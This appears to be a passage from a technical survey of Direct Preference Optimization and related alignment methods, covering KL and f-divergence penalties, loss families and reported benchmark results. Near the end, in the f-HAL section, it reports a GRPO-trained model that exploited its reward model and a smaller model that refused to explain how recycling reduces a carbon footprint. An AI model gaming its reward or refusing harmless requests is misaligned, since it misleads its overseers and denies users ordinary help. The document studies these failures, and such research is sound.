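The original experiments used models of up to 6 billion parameters, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The most controlled one trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone. A sentiment classifier supplied the preferences, so Rafailov and colleagues knew the true reward and could plot it against the KL divergence from the reference policy. They made 22 training runs across several methods, with β between 0.05 and 5 for DPO and KL targets between 3 and 12 for PPO, and evaluated each policy every 100 steps. DPO achieved the highest reward at every KL value, beating even a version of PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. That version had no reward-model error, so its shortfall must have come from the reinforcement learning itself.

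The comparison on summaries of Reddit posts used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, against 57% for PPO, with each method at its best sampling temperature. DPO's performance also dropped less at high temperatures, where PPO's could fall to the level of the base model. In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred DPO's 54% of the time when its instructions mentioned concision, but only 47% when they did not. The four-point gap between the win rates against human-written summaries is therefore weak evidence, since the judge's instructions can reverse the result.

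The transfer test applied the same summarisation models, without further training, to news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail.

| Method | Win rate at temperature 0 | Win rate at temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 36% | 31% |
| PPO | 26% | 23% |

Neither method matched the human-written summaries, but DPO still outperformed PPO, even though PPO had also trained on extra unlabelled prompts. Rafailov and colleagues called this initial evidence that DPO generalises about as well as PPO. They could not usefully compare the two on a third task, dialogue, because they tried a public PPO model and could not get it to outperform its base model. They instead compared DPO with picking the best of 128 samples by a learned reward, and DPO did about as well with a fraction of the computation.

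### How developers use DPO

By 2025, developers of open models mostly used DPO as one stage among several. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3, released in November 2025, with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Meta trained Llama 4, released in April 2025, with a light round of fine-tuning, then a longer stage of online reinforcement learning, then DPO. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, had no DPO stage. The companies with the strongest closed models generally publish too little about their training to show what part DPO plays.

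Reinforcement learning after DPO does not always need a learned reward model. In mathematics and programming, a program can check the answer, and developers often train on the results with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). This method samples several responses to a prompt and standardises their rewards within the group, so a response counts as good if its reward is above the group's average. Wang (2025) explains in *GIFT* that DPO alone can fall short on such tasks because it learns from existing responses, while the tasks may require the model to discover new ones.

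### Penalty, choice model and loss

DPO rests on three separate choices, and variants of it often change one while appearing to change another.

| Choice | What it determines | In DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Generator | How a probability ratio becomes a reward | KL penalty, so β log u |
| Model of human choice | How a reward gap becomes a probability of being preferred | Logistic function (Bradley–Terry) |
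| Loss | How much a wrong prediction costs | Negative log probability |

A change of generator gives f-DPO. The other two choices can vary while the KL penalty stays in place.

*Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) treats reward learning as binary classification, using the reward gap between two responses to predict which one won. The loss can then be any convex function of the gap in implicit reward, z, that is decreasing at zero. The logistic loss log(1 + exp(−z)) gives DPO, the squared loss (z − 1)² gives IPO, and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − z) gives SLiC. Other losses from the classification literature, such as exp(−z), had no corresponding preference-training algorithm at the time.

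Their Theorem 1 extends the case for dropping the reward model to the whole family of losses. For each loss, the policy that minimises it is the optimal KL-regularised policy for the reward function that minimises the same loss. This result does not depend on the Bradley–Terry model, although the meaning of the reward does. If Bradley–Terry holds, the logistic loss recovers the true reward up to the offset. The squared loss instead recovers a response's average chance of beating another response from the dataset, up to a constant and a scale factor.

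The difference is large in the running example. Suppose both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy, labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and β = 1.

| Loss | Reward of B minus A | Reward of C minus B | Policy (A, B, C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 1 | 1 | 0.179, 0.292, 0.529 |
| Exponential | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.325, 0.322, 0.353 |
| Squared | 0.43 | 0.38 | 0.354, 0.327, 0.319 |

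The exponential loss halves every gap, so with unlimited data it gives the same policy as DPO at β = 2. The squared loss also changes the relative sizes of the gaps. It can never put two responses more than 2 apart, because it measures win rates. This limit was what made IPO attractive for preferences that always go the same way.

The loss also affects how strongly training holds the policy to the reference. Tang and colleagues expand it for small departures, writing ρ for the difference between the log ratios of the preferred and rejected responses:

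average of f(βρ) ≈ f(0) + f'(0) β × (average of ρ) + ½ f''(0) β² × (average of ρ²).

Since f'(0) is negative, the middle term rewards the policy for ranking the pairs correctly. The last term penalises departures from the reference, and its relative strength is β|f''(0)/f'(0)|. The ratio |f''(0)/f'(0)| is 1/2 for the logistic loss and 1 for the squared loss, so DPO at β = 0.2 behaves like IPO at β = 0.1 when the policy is near the reference. Comparing losses at the same β therefore confounds the choice of loss with the strength of the penalty, as it does when comparing generators. Tang and colleagues found in their experiments that different losses had similar trade-offs between regularisation and performance, but different best values of β.

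The squared term averages over responses in the dataset, whereas the KL penalty in RLHF averages over the policy's own responses. Without preferences, the reference policy is optimal under both penalties, but the two can differ widely for other policies.

### Does the loss need a theory of choice?

DPO's justification in terms of human behaviour came from the Bradley–Terry model, which most variants keep. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *DPO Unchained* that this restriction is unnecessary. They start from a more general theory in which a labeller may decline to choose between two responses, so the probabilities of the two choices can sum to less than 1. The probability of choosing one response over the other is an increasing function F of the reward gap.

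Their main result uses proper losses, which are losses whose expected value is lowest when the predicted probabilities are the true ones. They prove that for any strictly increasing function ψ, applied to the negative of the reward gap, and any strictly increasing choice function, there is a strictly proper loss that connects the two. A developer can therefore pick the training loss without first committing to a model of choice. The loss need not be convex, but it must keep falling as the preferred response's reward advantage grows. The squared loss does not meet this condition because it rises again once the gap exceeds 1.

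The theorem guarantees that a suitable proper loss exists, but training uses only one half of that loss, and the two halves match only in symmetric cases. The model of choice therefore still matters to anyone who wants to use the implicit reward to predict people's choices. With the exponential loss in the example, training gives C an implicit reward 1 higher than A's, rather than 2 higher. Applying the Bradley–Terry formula to that difference would predict that labellers choose C 73.1% of the time, when the true figure is 88.1%. The choice function σ(2z) would give the correct figure.

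Zhou and colleagues also show that their theory covers two popular additions to DPO. One requires the preferred response to lead by a fixed margin, which corresponds to a labeller who sometimes abstains. The other divides a response's log probability by its number of tokens, to stop length from affecting the comparison. The theory does not cover f-DPO or χPO, because it generalises the KL penalty to Bregman divergences rather than f-divergences. KL belongs to both families.

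The experimental support is thin so far. Zhou and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model using a non-convex loss that levels off for badly misranked pairs. With the loss set to level off at three different values, the resulting models won 44.6%, 54.5% and 53.0% of comparisons against models trained with the exponential loss, averaged over two runs. Zhou and colleagues call this a toy experiment, and they did not compare their loss with DPO's logistic loss.

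### Matching ratios

Kim, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution*, change the loss but keep DPO's optimal policy. They observe that this policy satisfies

π*(y_w|x) / π*(y_l|x) = [π_ref(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] × [P(y_w preferred) / P(y_l preferred)]^(1/β),

an equation with no reward and no Z(x). In the example, the odds of C against A are 0.4 under the reference, and labellers choose C by 7.389 to 1. At β = 1 the optimal odds are therefore 2.96, which agrees with the probabilities 0.529 and 0.179.

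DPO then amounts to estimating a ratio. The target is the odds that the rejected response would have won, and the model's estimate is R = exp(β log u_l − β log u_w). Kim and colleagues measure the error of the estimate with a Bregman divergence, using a convex function h. The target odds are unknown for any single comparison, but they show that minimising

h'(R) R − h(R) − h'(1/R),

averaged over the data, is equivalent to minimising the divergence. One choice of h gives DPO. Every valid choice has the same optimum if the policy can represent any distribution.

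The choice of h changes only the weight on each comparison. The recommended version, called SBA, has a parameter λ that shifts weight between pairs. At λ = 1, a comparison that the policy ranks correctly with a reward gap of 2 has weight 1.85, against 0.119 in DPO, and one that it ranks incorrectly by the same gap has weight 13.7, against 0.881. The ratio between the two weights is 7.39 in both methods, so the opposing effects cancel at the same reward gap. But SBA still updates strongly on pairs that the policy already ranks confidently, while DPO barely updates on them.

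Kim and colleagues tested this on dialogue with Pythia-2.8B. GPT-4 preferred the SBA model's answers to the preferred answers in the dataset 57.0% of the time, compared with 48.5% for DPO, and the SBA model's answers were also more varied. On Reddit summaries, the win rates were 61.0% for SBA and 47.0% for DPO. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of open-ended questions, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 55.9% with SBA added to SimPO, a variant of DPO with no reference model, and 53.7% with SimPO alone. Every choice of h has the same ideal optimum, so any real gain must come from how limited models behave before they reach it, and developers cannot use the equivalence of these losses to choose between them.

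### Optimism and pessimism

The original DPO learns from a fixed dataset. In online DPO, the current policy generates new pairs of responses in each round, a person or another model compares them, and training continues on the enlarged dataset. Xie and colleagues prove that online DPO can take extremely long to find a good response that the reference policy rarely gives. In their example with only two possible responses, online DPO has a fixed positive probability of staying at least 1/8 below the best objective value for ½ exp(1/(8β)) rounds, which is about 134,000 rounds at β = 0.01.

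The XPO algorithm adds one term to the DPO loss, α times the sum of log π(y|x) over responses that the reference policy wrote. At the optimum, β times the log ratio of the policy's probability for a response to the reference's equals the response's reward minus V(x), the best achievable objective. For a given reward, a lower log probability on the reference's responses therefore implies a higher V(x). Among policies that fit the comparisons about equally well, the added term favours those that imply a higher V(x), which reinforcement learning theory calls optimism. The policy earns a high reward if the optimistic guess is right, and otherwise the next comparisons correct it. XPO also compares each new response with one from the reference, because pairs written entirely by the current policy can stop it from improving.

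Xie and colleagues prove that XPO comes within ε of the best objective after a number of comparisons proportional to C/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors and terms that depend on the range of rewards. C measures how well a single, ideally chosen set of responses could represent those of every candidate policy. The bound does not grow exponentially with 1/β, but they assume that some candidate policy is exactly optimal and that training can minimise a non-convex loss.

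In a preliminary test, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model trained with three rounds of XPO scored 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2% on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests. The same procedure without the extra term gave scores of 27.3% and 24.9%. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can shift these scores by 3 to 4 points, so the difference may be noise.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2025) develops a similar method, VPO, for both online training and fixed datasets. Online, VPO favours rewards whose best achievable objective is high, as XPO does. With a fixed dataset it favours rewards for which this value is low, because no new data will correct an overestimate. Adding a constant to every reward would raise the best achievable objective without changing any comparison, so VPO requires the reward to average zero under a chosen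 calibration policy. The best achievable objective then equals −β times the average of log(π/π_ref) under the calibration policy, so VPO can add it to the DPO loss without a reward model. In the running example, with the reference policy as calibration, the rewards become −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3, and the best achievable objective is 0.327.

The effect of the pessimistic version is clearest where the comparisons give no information. If the dataset compares only A with B, the DPO loss determines the odds between them but not the probability of C. The added term is lowest when C has its reference probability of 0.2, so VPO keeps C at 0.2.

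Cen and colleagues found that DPO's accuracy on multiple-choice science questions fell as training continued, while VPO's stayed steady. The online results were closer, with VPO winning about 45% of direct comparisons with online DPO in summarisation, losing 41% and tying the rest. VPO's online guarantee is weaker than XPO's because it assumes that rewards are linear in known features and its error bound still grows exponentially with 1/β.

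### Given rewards, chosen pairs and partial rankings

GIFT, the algorithm in Wang's paper, uses the implicit reward even though it has an explicit one. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, and a reward model or an answer checker scores them. GIFT standardises the scores and the responses' log ratios within each group, then trains the policy to reduce the squared difference between the two. Subtracting the group mean removes the offset, and dividing by the standard deviation removes β.

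A policy has zero loss exactly when it is the optimal KL-regularised policy for some positive β, which may differ between prompts. Wang presents this as replacing a hand-tuned β with one that adapts to each prompt. But since every positive β gives zero loss, the loss cannot determine how far the policy should move from the reference, so in practice the distance must depend on the course of training.

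GIFT's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 48.8% with 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models, against 35.3% for GRPO, and 61.4% against 53.1% with 32 billion parameters. At the smaller size, GIFT's answers were nearly twice as long as GRPO's, and it scored slightly lower than GRPO on Arena-Hard after correction for style (3.0 against 3.2). GIFT also learned faster than GRPO and two related methods on competition mathematics.

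The implicit reward can also help to choose training data. Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, score each comparison with an existing DPO model and its reference, then keep the 10% in which the preferred response has the smallest lead in implicit reward. They justify this by pointing out that DPO gives more weight to comparisons with small leads. On four datasets, their method outperformed five other selection methods and, in most cases, matched or beat training on the full dataset.

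The justification covers only comparisons in which the lead is zero or positive. Qi and colleagues rank by the signed gap, so they first select the comparisons in which the existing model scores the rejected response furthest above the chosen one. In the running example, with an accurate model and equal numbers of each pair, the lower-reward response wins 22% of comparisons. The selected 10% would all be comparisons of this kind, and a policy trained on them would learn the reverse ranking. The good results suggest that negative gaps in real datasets often reflect the existing model's mistakes, or difficult cases it has not learned, more than labellers' errors.

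Yamashita and colleagues extend the substitution beyond pairs with POLPO, their method for ranking programs by the tests they pass. Suppose program A passes tests 1 and 2, program B passes only test 3, and program C passes only test 1. A is clearly better than C, but neither can be ranked against B without deciding which tests matter more. POLPO adds up the Plackett–Luce probabilities of the three complete rankings that put A above C, and maximises the total. B's score cancels, which leaves exactly the DPO loss for A and C.

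A small synthetic experiment compared POLPO with GRPO. The policy had to fill in the branches of a program so that it gave the right output for 60 inputs. POLPO reached a 90% chance of writing a fully correct program in all five runs on each of three versions of the task, after about 100,000 sampled programs. GRPO never reached 90% within 512,000 samples when only fully correct programs earned a reward. When the reward was the share of inputs passed, GRPO reached 90% in three, three and one of the five runs on the three versions.

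The hardest version shows how a summed reward can mislead. The program had to print "Fizz" for multiples of 3, "Buzz" for multiples of 11, and "FizzBuzz" for multiples of both. After 153,600 samples, the GRPO policy trained on the pass rate got 98% of inputs right on average, but got 33 right only 0.03% of the time.

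## The view that the KL penalty should be replaced

Researchers who would replace the KL penalty accept that a reward can be read back from an optimal policy, and most of them also accept one-step training on preferences. They object to the logarithm. It is one link function among many, and the link determines how strongly the optimal policy reacts to reward. Differentiating r = β f'(u) + λ, while treating λ as fixed, gives

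change in log u ≈ (change in r / β) × 1/(u f''(u)).

A rise in reward of 1% of β therefore raises a response's probability by about 1% times 1/(u f''(u)), a factor that can depend on how far the policy has already moved.

| Penalty | Reaction factor | At u = 0.01 | At u = 1 | At u = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Forward KL | u | 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 1 + u | 1.01 | 2 | 101 |
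| Mixed chi-squared and KL | 1/(1 + u) | 0.99 | 0.5 | 0.01 |

Under forward KL, the policy is barely sensitive to the rewards of responses it has made rare, but very sensitive to the rewards of responses it has made common. Under the mixed penalty, it is about as sensitive to the rewards of the rare responses as it would be under reverse KL, and barely sensitive to those of the common ones.

Wang and colleagues want more varied responses, which is a reason to try forward KL or Jensen–Shannon. Huang and colleagues want protection against errors in the learned reward, which is a reason to use the mixed penalty. These aims conflict, because forward KL can make a one-in-a-million response common if the learned reward overrates it.

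### f-DPO and the diversity argument

At the small values of β that developers use, a reverse KL penalty lets training make disliked responses extremely rare. Suppose β = 0.1, two responses differ by 2 in reward, and the better one is twice as likely under the trained policy as under the reference policy. The worse response then falls to about four billionths of its reference probability under reverse KL, but only to about 5% under forward KL.

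f-DPO applies this idea by using a general link in the DPO loss, which becomes −log σ(β f'(u_w) − β f'(u_l)). Its gradient for one comparison is

−β w [s(u_w) ∇ log π(y_w|x) − s(u_l) ∇ log π(y_l|x)], with s(u) = u f''(u) and w = σ(β f'(u_l) − β f'(u_w)).

In DPO, s is always 1, so the loss pushes the preferred response's log probability up as strongly as it pushes the rejected response's down. Under forward KL, s(u) = 1/u, so if the preferred response has a ratio of 2 and the rejected one a ratio of 0.5, the downward push is four times as strong as the upward one.

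In 2023, Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open language model, on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons using six penalties. They generated 25 responses to each test prompt and measured how much the responses varied. Distinct-2, in the last column, is the share of two-word sequences that are different from one another.

| Penalty | Accuracy (%) | Entropy | Distinct-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
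| Reverse KL | 67.19 | 12.25 | 0.151 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 66.80 | 12.31 | 0.159 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.3 | 59.77 | 12.85 | 0.199 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.5 | 61.72 | 12.90 | 0.206 |
| α-divergence, α = 0.7 | 57.42 | 12.98 | 0.202 |
| Forward KL | 54.30 | 13.01 | 0.210 |

Accuracy here is most likely the share of held-out comparisons in which the preferred response has the higher implicit reward, since the DPO code that Wang and colleagues adapted reports this measure. All six figures are multiples of 1/256, which suggests a test set of 256 comparisons. If so, reverse KL beat Jensen–Shannon by one comparison, and the standard error of each accuracy is about 3 points. The 13-point drop from reverse to forward KL is too large to be noise.

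The theory does not predict this drop. These links are all increasing, so the implicit reward ranks two responses by their probability ratios whichever link the developer chose. If training had reached the optimum under each penalty, all six policies would have ranked the comparisons identically. The lower accuracies therefore come from imperfect training or poor generalisation. An accuracy of 54% is close to guessing, and a policy that had learned little would also have kept much of the reference policy's variety. To show that forward KL gives a better trade-off, the experiment would have had to compare it with a reverse KL policy of the same accuracy, for instance one with a larger β.

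In the same work, Wang and colleagues also compared f-DPO with PPO. On film reviews, f-DPO achieved more reward for a given divergence from the reference, even though PPO trained on the true reward. PPO became unstable when they subtracted a forward KL or Jensen–Shannon penalty from the reward, because these penalties fluctuate much more than reverse KL and made the value network hard to train. Applying the penalty as a separate loss term helped. On MT-Bench, a set of conversations that GPT-4 grades, f-DPO matched or outperformed PPO.

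### How far a penalty can protect variety

Under any of the penalties in the table, two responses with equal rewards have the same ratio of optimal to reference probability. If the reference policy gives one correct proof 300 times as often as another, the optimal policy does too, whether the penalty is reverse KL, forward KL or the mixed penalty. *SAGE* (2026) criticises reverse KL because it stabilises training but limits exploration in reasoning tasks to what the reference policy already does. This is a fair description of the optimum, but changing the generator would not make the rarer proof more common relative to the other.

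A different generator can change only how much probability worse responses keep, and the effect is not always in the expected direction. In the running example at β = 1, the optimal policy has an entropy of 1.004 under reverse KL and 0.985 under forward KL. Forward KL keeps more probability on response A but also puts more on C, so the policy is slightly less varied.

When β is small, forward KL does keep more variety, though it also tends towards a single answer. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that, under a forward KL penalty, all the responses except the best share a probability of at most

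β (1 − π_ref(best)) / Δ,

where Δ is the gap in reward between the best response and the runner-up. At β = 0.1 in the running example, this limit is 8%. The true figure is 5.4%, against 0.007% under reverse KL. The share of the worse responses falls in proportion to β/Δ under forward KL and exponentially under reverse KL, so forward KL delays the collapse without preventing it.

Whether the extra variety helps depends on the task. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* finds that reverse KL works better than forward KL on mathematics with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, probably because forward KL keeps more randomness than mathematical reasoning can use. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) reports that forward KL works better. Its penalty pulls the policy towards a modified copy of itself, which is meant to protect unusual but promising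 tokens. Reverse KL made the policy imitate this rough guide closely, while forward KL only stopped it from discarding tokens that were plausible under it. The two results do not contradict each other, because the experiments penalise departures from different distributions. *Balancing Performance and Diversity in GRPO Autoregressive Text-to-Image Post-Training* (2026) extends the comparison to models that generate images token by token.

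### Coverage and errors in the reward

The case for protection starts from the fact that preference data say most about responses that the reference policy often gives. The coverage coefficient measures how far a policy strays from these responses. It is the average probability ratio under the policy itself:

C(π) = Σ π(y|x)² / π_ref(y|x).

It equals 1 for the reference policy and is larger for any other.

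| Policy | Coverage coefficient | KL(π \|\| π_ref) |
|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 0 |
| Optimal under reverse KL at β = 1 | 1.75 | 0.323 |
| Always C | 5 | 1.609 |
| Always a one-in-a-million response | 1,000,000 | 13.8 |

The coefficient limits how badly a learned reward can mislead. Let e(y) be the error in the learned reward of response y, once the offset is fixed, and let ε² be the average of e(y)² under the reference policy. The average error on the policy's own responses is then

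Σ π(y|x) |e(y)| = E_ref[u |e|] ≤ √(E_ref[u²]) × √(E_ref[e²]) = √C(π) × ε,

by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If ε = 0.1, the average error is at most 0.13 for the optimal policy and 0.22 for always giving C. For always giving a one-in-a-million response, the limit is 100, which is no limit at all.

The halved chi-squared divergence equals (C − 1)/2, so a chi-squared penalty grows linearly with C, while the possible overestimate grows only with √C. The overestimate can therefore exceed the penalty by at most ε + ε²/(2β), however far the policy moves. A KL penalty does not guarantee such a bound, because it grows only with the logarithm of how rare the chosen response is.

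This is a form of pessimism, which means judging each option by the worst case that the data allow. Huang and colleagues argue that much over-optimisation happens because existing algorithms use the data badly, rather than because the data contain too little information.

### χPO

χPO uses the mixed penalty, in which the chi-squared part provides the protection and the KL part keeps every probability positive. Its loss is DPO's with u + log u in place of log u and a clip on the reward gap:

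−log σ( clip[ β(u_w + log u_w) − β(u_l + log u_l) ] ).

The clip replaces values above 2R with 2R and values below −2R with −2R, where possible rewards range from 0 to R. Huang and colleagues included it because probability ratios have no upper limit. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses the same combined penalty for data that include ratings as well as comparisons, and also keeps the KL part so that the optimal policy has a usable formula.

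The main theorem compares the χPO policy with any other policy π′ that a developer might have hoped to match. With n comparisons and the best choice of β, the χPO policy's expected true reward falls short of that of π′ by at most a constant times

V exp(2R) √( C(π′) log(|Π|/δ) / n ),

with probability 1 − δ. Here |Π| is the number of policies that training can choose from, and V is a limit on the differences in implicit reward that these policies can represent. Halving the shortfall takes four times as many comparisons. Guaranteeing the same shortfall relative to always giving C takes 2.9 times as many comparisons as it does relative to the optimal policy in the table, because their coverage coefficients are 5 and 1.75.

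The theorem assumes that both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy, that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model, and that one of the available policies is exactly optimal under the mixed penalty. The factor exp(2R) is already about 55 when R = 2, though Huang and colleagues say all earlier results based on Bradley–Terry share it. The best β depends on C(π′) and the true rewards, and Huang and colleagues know of no way to find it from data. A β chosen without knowing these gives a weaker guarantee, with C(π′) in place of its square root.

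The guarantee for DPO is weaker still, because it depends on the largest coverage coefficient among all available policies. A single policy that favours rare responses can spoil it, even if the policy the developer hopes to match is well covered.

The result relies on the Bradley–Terry model. Huang and colleagues prove that if preferences can be cyclical, no algorithm can have a guarantee that depends only on coverage of the policy it is meant to match, however much data it has. For this case they propose a version of χPO that trains against its own earlier policies, but its guarantee requires broader coverage.

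### An example with a misleading reward

An example from Huang and colleagues shows the difference between the two penalties. The reference policy gives a safe response 50% of the time, a common bad response 40% of the time, and two rare responses 5% of the time each. The safe response has a reward of 0.5, one of the rare responses has a reward of 1, and the other two responses have a reward of 0. The developer does not know which rare response is the good one. About 12% of datasets with ten comparisons contain neither rare response. Suppose the developer has such a dataset and the fitted reward favours the wrong rare response.

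| Policy | Safe | Rare, good | Rare, overrated | Common, bad | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.500 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.400 | 0.300 |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 0.436 | 0.004 | 0.532 | 0.029 | 0.222 |
| DPO, β = 0.4 | 0.622 | 0.018 | 0.217 | 0.143 | 0.329 |
| χPO, β = 0.2 | 0.696 | 0.017 | 0.155 | 0.132 | 0.365 |

At β = 0.2, DPO gives the overrated response more than half the time and does worse than the reference policy, while χPO does better than the reference with the same mistaken reward. The mixed penalty is twice as strong as KL near the reference, so DPO at β = 0.4 is a fairer comparison, and χPO's advantage over it is much smaller. Huang and colleagues also construct a more elaborate case in which no single β lets DPO avoid both over-optimisation and excessive caution.

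They prove that adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO, as Cen and colleagues do in the pessimistic version of VPO, does not solve this problem either. The earlier guarantees for that approach require the set of available policies to be convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of any two of its policies. Language models with a fixed architecture do not have this property.

### Summarisation experiments and long responses

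Huang and colleagues tested χPO by training Pythia 1B to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4o compared the summaries with a baseline, and the table gives average win rates over three runs.

| β | Passes through the data | χPO (%) | DPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

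The first row is a standard setting for DPO, and the difference there is well within the noise. χPO's advantage appears when training runs for longer or the penalty is very weak. Its policies also stayed closer to the reference at the same β. The experiment is good evidence that χPO degrades less than DPO under bad settings, but the best results of the two methods are nearly equal. A developer who can tune β and stop training at the right time would gain little from switching, at least on this task.

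These summaries are only a sentence or two long, and longer responses are harder for χPO because a response's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios. If each of 200 tokens is 5% more probable than under the reference policy, the response's ratio is about 17,000. At β = 0.05, log u then contributes 0.49 to the implicit reward, and u contributes 865. When R = 2, the clip cuts the reward gap to 4, and the comparison no longer contributes a gradient. If labellers had rejected this response, the clip would remove the gradient that should make it less probable.

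The upper limit on the optimal ratio is also much tighter for long responses, at roughly 1 + R/β compared with exp(R/β) under KL. At these settings it is about 41 for the whole response, so over 200 tokens the probability of each token can rise by only 1.9% on average. The lower limit is as loose as under KL, so a χPO policy can still make a long response extremely rare.

### Online learning with other penalties

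Online training can collect comparisons where the reward is uncertain. Wu and colleagues give the first guarantees for online RLHF with general f-divergence penalties. They measure regret, the sum over T rounds of the gap between the best possible value of the penalised objective and the value that round's policy achieves.

Their first algorithm fits an explicit reward to all the comparisons so far, adds a bonus for responses whose reward is still uncertain, and computes the optimal policy for the reward plus the bonus. Its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds T. This holds if the true reward is among finitely many candidates and f satisfies the condition at zero.

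The bound depends on f through the largest value of the reaction factor 1/(u f''(u)). This is 1 for reverse KL and less than 1 for the mixed penalty. For forward KL, it is the largest probability ratio of any policy that training might produce. In the earlier example, where a response's probability rose from one in a million to one half under forward KL, that ratio is 500,000. The bound grows logarithmically under every penalty, but its constant factor can be large enough to make it useless.

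The second algorithm avoids calculating the bonus, which takes a lot of compute. It samples responses in proportion to π_ref/f''(u), which favours those whose probabilities would change most if their estimated rewards were wrong. Under KL, this sampling distribution is the current policy. Since a bad early estimate could cause the algorithm to miss an important response, it also draws some pairs with one response from a distribution tilted towards high estimated reward and the other from a distribution tilted towards low estimated reward. After T rounds, its policy's shortfall is proportional to 1/T.

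Wu and colleagues ran only synthetic tests, with ten possible actions and rewards linear in 25 features. The second algorithm did best, and policies under the mixed penalty had smaller shortfalls than those under KL. That comparison is biased towards the mixed penalty, because their version is three times as strong as KL near the reference at the same β. A stronger penalty keeps every policy closer to the reference, which limits how large the shortfall can be.

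### Uses of f that leave the penalty alone

Several algorithms have an f-divergence in their name but keep the KL penalty's implicit reward, β log u. In these methods f acts as a loss, so changing it does not change the link between an optimal policy and its reward.

Han, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *f-PO*, treat alignment as matching the policy to a target distribution. The target is the optimal policy under the usual KL penalty, and the f-divergence measures the distance still to go. For a single comparison in which the policy's gap in implicit reward is z, the loss is

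(1 − s) f(σ(z)/(1 − s)) + s f(σ(−z)/s),

where s is a small number that allows for mistaken labels. The generator −log u gives DPO as s approaches zero, and u log u gives an earlier algorithm called EXO. With an α-divergence, f-PO reached a length-controlled win rate of up to 45.3% on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

If the rewards are known and training is perfect, every f leads to the same policy, but with ordinary preference labels the policy depends on f. In the running example, suppose that s = 0.01 and the data compare only A with C. The generator −log u then gives a reward gap of 1.93, close to the true gap of 2, but u log u gives 3.50. Using u log u amounts to treating each label as nearly certain and averaging the resulting gaps, so it overestimates the gap when labellers disagree.

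*f-GRPO and Beyond* (Haldar, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses f to measure the difference between good and bad responses. Its algorithm, f-GRPO, samples a group of responses to each prompt and divides them into those with above-average and below-average reward. It then trains the log ratios to distinguish the two sets, using a loss that estimates the f-divergence between them. With the recommended generators, repeated training concentrates the policy on the responses with the highest reward. The final log ratios are therefore infinite and no longer measure how much better one response is than another.

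On mathematics, the gains over ordinary GRPO were small. When Haldar and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on one dataset, the chi-squared version raised accuracy from 60.6% to 61.7% on MATH500 and from 8.5% to 10.4% on AIME 2024. The best generator varied with the dataset and model size, and the KL version ranked below GRPO in two of the six set-ups.

f-HAL combines f-GRPO with training on preference pairs, to improve safety when the only available reward is a learned one. On a combined score for safety and usefulness, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with GRPO reached 38.2. It had learned to exploit the reward model, and a smaller model trained with GRPO refused to explain how recycling reduces a carbon footprint. f-HAL scored between 53.3 and 66.3, depending on f. Training on the preference pairs alone scored between 51.2 and 66.1, so most of the improvement over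 GRPO came from the pairs.

*Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs* (Haldar, Xing and Song, 2026) extends the method to rankings of several responses. Its algorithm, f-RPO, compares how often a response appears as the better option with how often it appears as the worse one. The paper proves that the optimal implicit reward never reverses the true order, but the sizes of the gaps between rewards depend on f. In the running example, where the true gaps are both 1 and pairs are drawn from the reference policy, the formula gives gaps of 0.88 and 0.87 for the generator −log u, and 1.55 and 3.68 for chi-squared.

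In their tests on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models of up to 8 billion parameters, total variation and −log u did best. Total variation would give almost no information about the size of a reward gap if used as a penalty, so its good results as a loss are not evidence that it would make a good penalty.

### The case for keeping KL

Han and colleagues object that researchers choose the convex function in preference losses by trial and error, with little theory to guide them. They are criticising the family of losses that Tang and colleagues unified, in which the convex function acts on the log ratio. They make only a narrower point about f-DPO, which is that it uses the f-divergence solely as a penalty. Their objection about the lack of theory still applies to the diversity argument, since no theorem establishes which convex function gives the right amount of variety for a task. It is weaker against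 χPO, because the chi-squared divergence is the quantity that limits the error in the learned reward.

They also object that the relation between reward and policy holds only at the optimum, which training may not reach. This is true of every penalty, including KL. Under a convex penalty, a policy with full support is always optimal for its own implicit reward, so imperfect training puts in doubt only whether that reward matches people's preferences.

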